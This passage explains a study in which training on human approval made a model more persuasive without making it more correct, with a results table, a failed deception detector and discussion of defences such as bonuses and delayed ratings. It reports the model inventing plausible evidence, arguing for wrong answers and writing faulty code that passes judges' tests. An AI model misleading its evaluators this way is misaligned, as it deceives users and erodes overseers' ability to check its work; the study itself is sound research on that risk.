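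For the text questions, the model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes and another with a reward model based on judgements of this task. For programming, the model received a reward for passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes for each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. A false positive is a wrong answer that a judge accepted. The last column covers questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

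| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Judges' error rate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Text questions, task judgements | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the middle row, the judges ended up wrong more often than chance. Judges put in as much effort as before, since those reading text used the full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Most individual judges got worse, although the programming result is less certain because it comes from only ten people (p = 0.049).

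The trained model invented more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the tests the judges wrote, while the original model's faulty programs usually failed the first one. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its mistakes misled people far less often. The flawed reward was therefore at least partly to blame for the misleading answers.

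The study also tested an automatic detector that looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. This kind of detector worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the models from this study.

### Better incentives and better judgements

Paying the judges more for correct verdicts did not protect them in this experiment. For the text questions, they earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Such a bonus rewards effort and honesty, but it can't help people who believe a false argument. It also requires someone to know the right answer.

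The programming bonus encouraged students to exaggerate their confidence. A student who claimed to be certain earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who claimed to be 75% sure earned $4 or $2. Someone who thought a program had a 60% chance of being correct could expect 0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1 = $5.80 by claiming certainty, but only $3.20 by claiming to be 75% sure. The bonus was therefore not a proper scoring rule, under which people expect to earn the most by reporting their true confidence. Wen and colleagues had deliberately discouraged undecided answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidence as a probability.

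Giving judges more time is another possible defence. The correct answers to the text questions came from groups of three to five people without a time limit, so careful readers can often reach an agreed answer. But the reward model in the middle row of the table also used task judgements from people without a time limit, and the model trained with it still misled its judges. Those people had judged arguments by humans and GPT-4, not the new arguments the model developed during training.

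Decoupled approval, in which people rate an action the agent may not have carried out, would not solve this problem either. It cancels influence that raises every rating equally, but a misleading argument raises only the rating of the answer that contains it. That argument can mislead an independent judge in the same way that it misleads the user.

Delaying the judgement would help when the user learns the truth later. A traveller who rates a booking assistant at once may reward a false confirmation, but would not do so after arriving at the airport without a ticket. This benefit is largely untested, since none of these experiments compared immediate ratings with ones given after the truth was known. Williams and colleagues included a setting in which simulated users acted on the advice before giving a later rating, but the users enjoyed the harmful activity at first, so the later rating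 rewarded the bad advice. Where harm appears slowly, as with smoking, the rating might have to wait for decades to discourage such advice.
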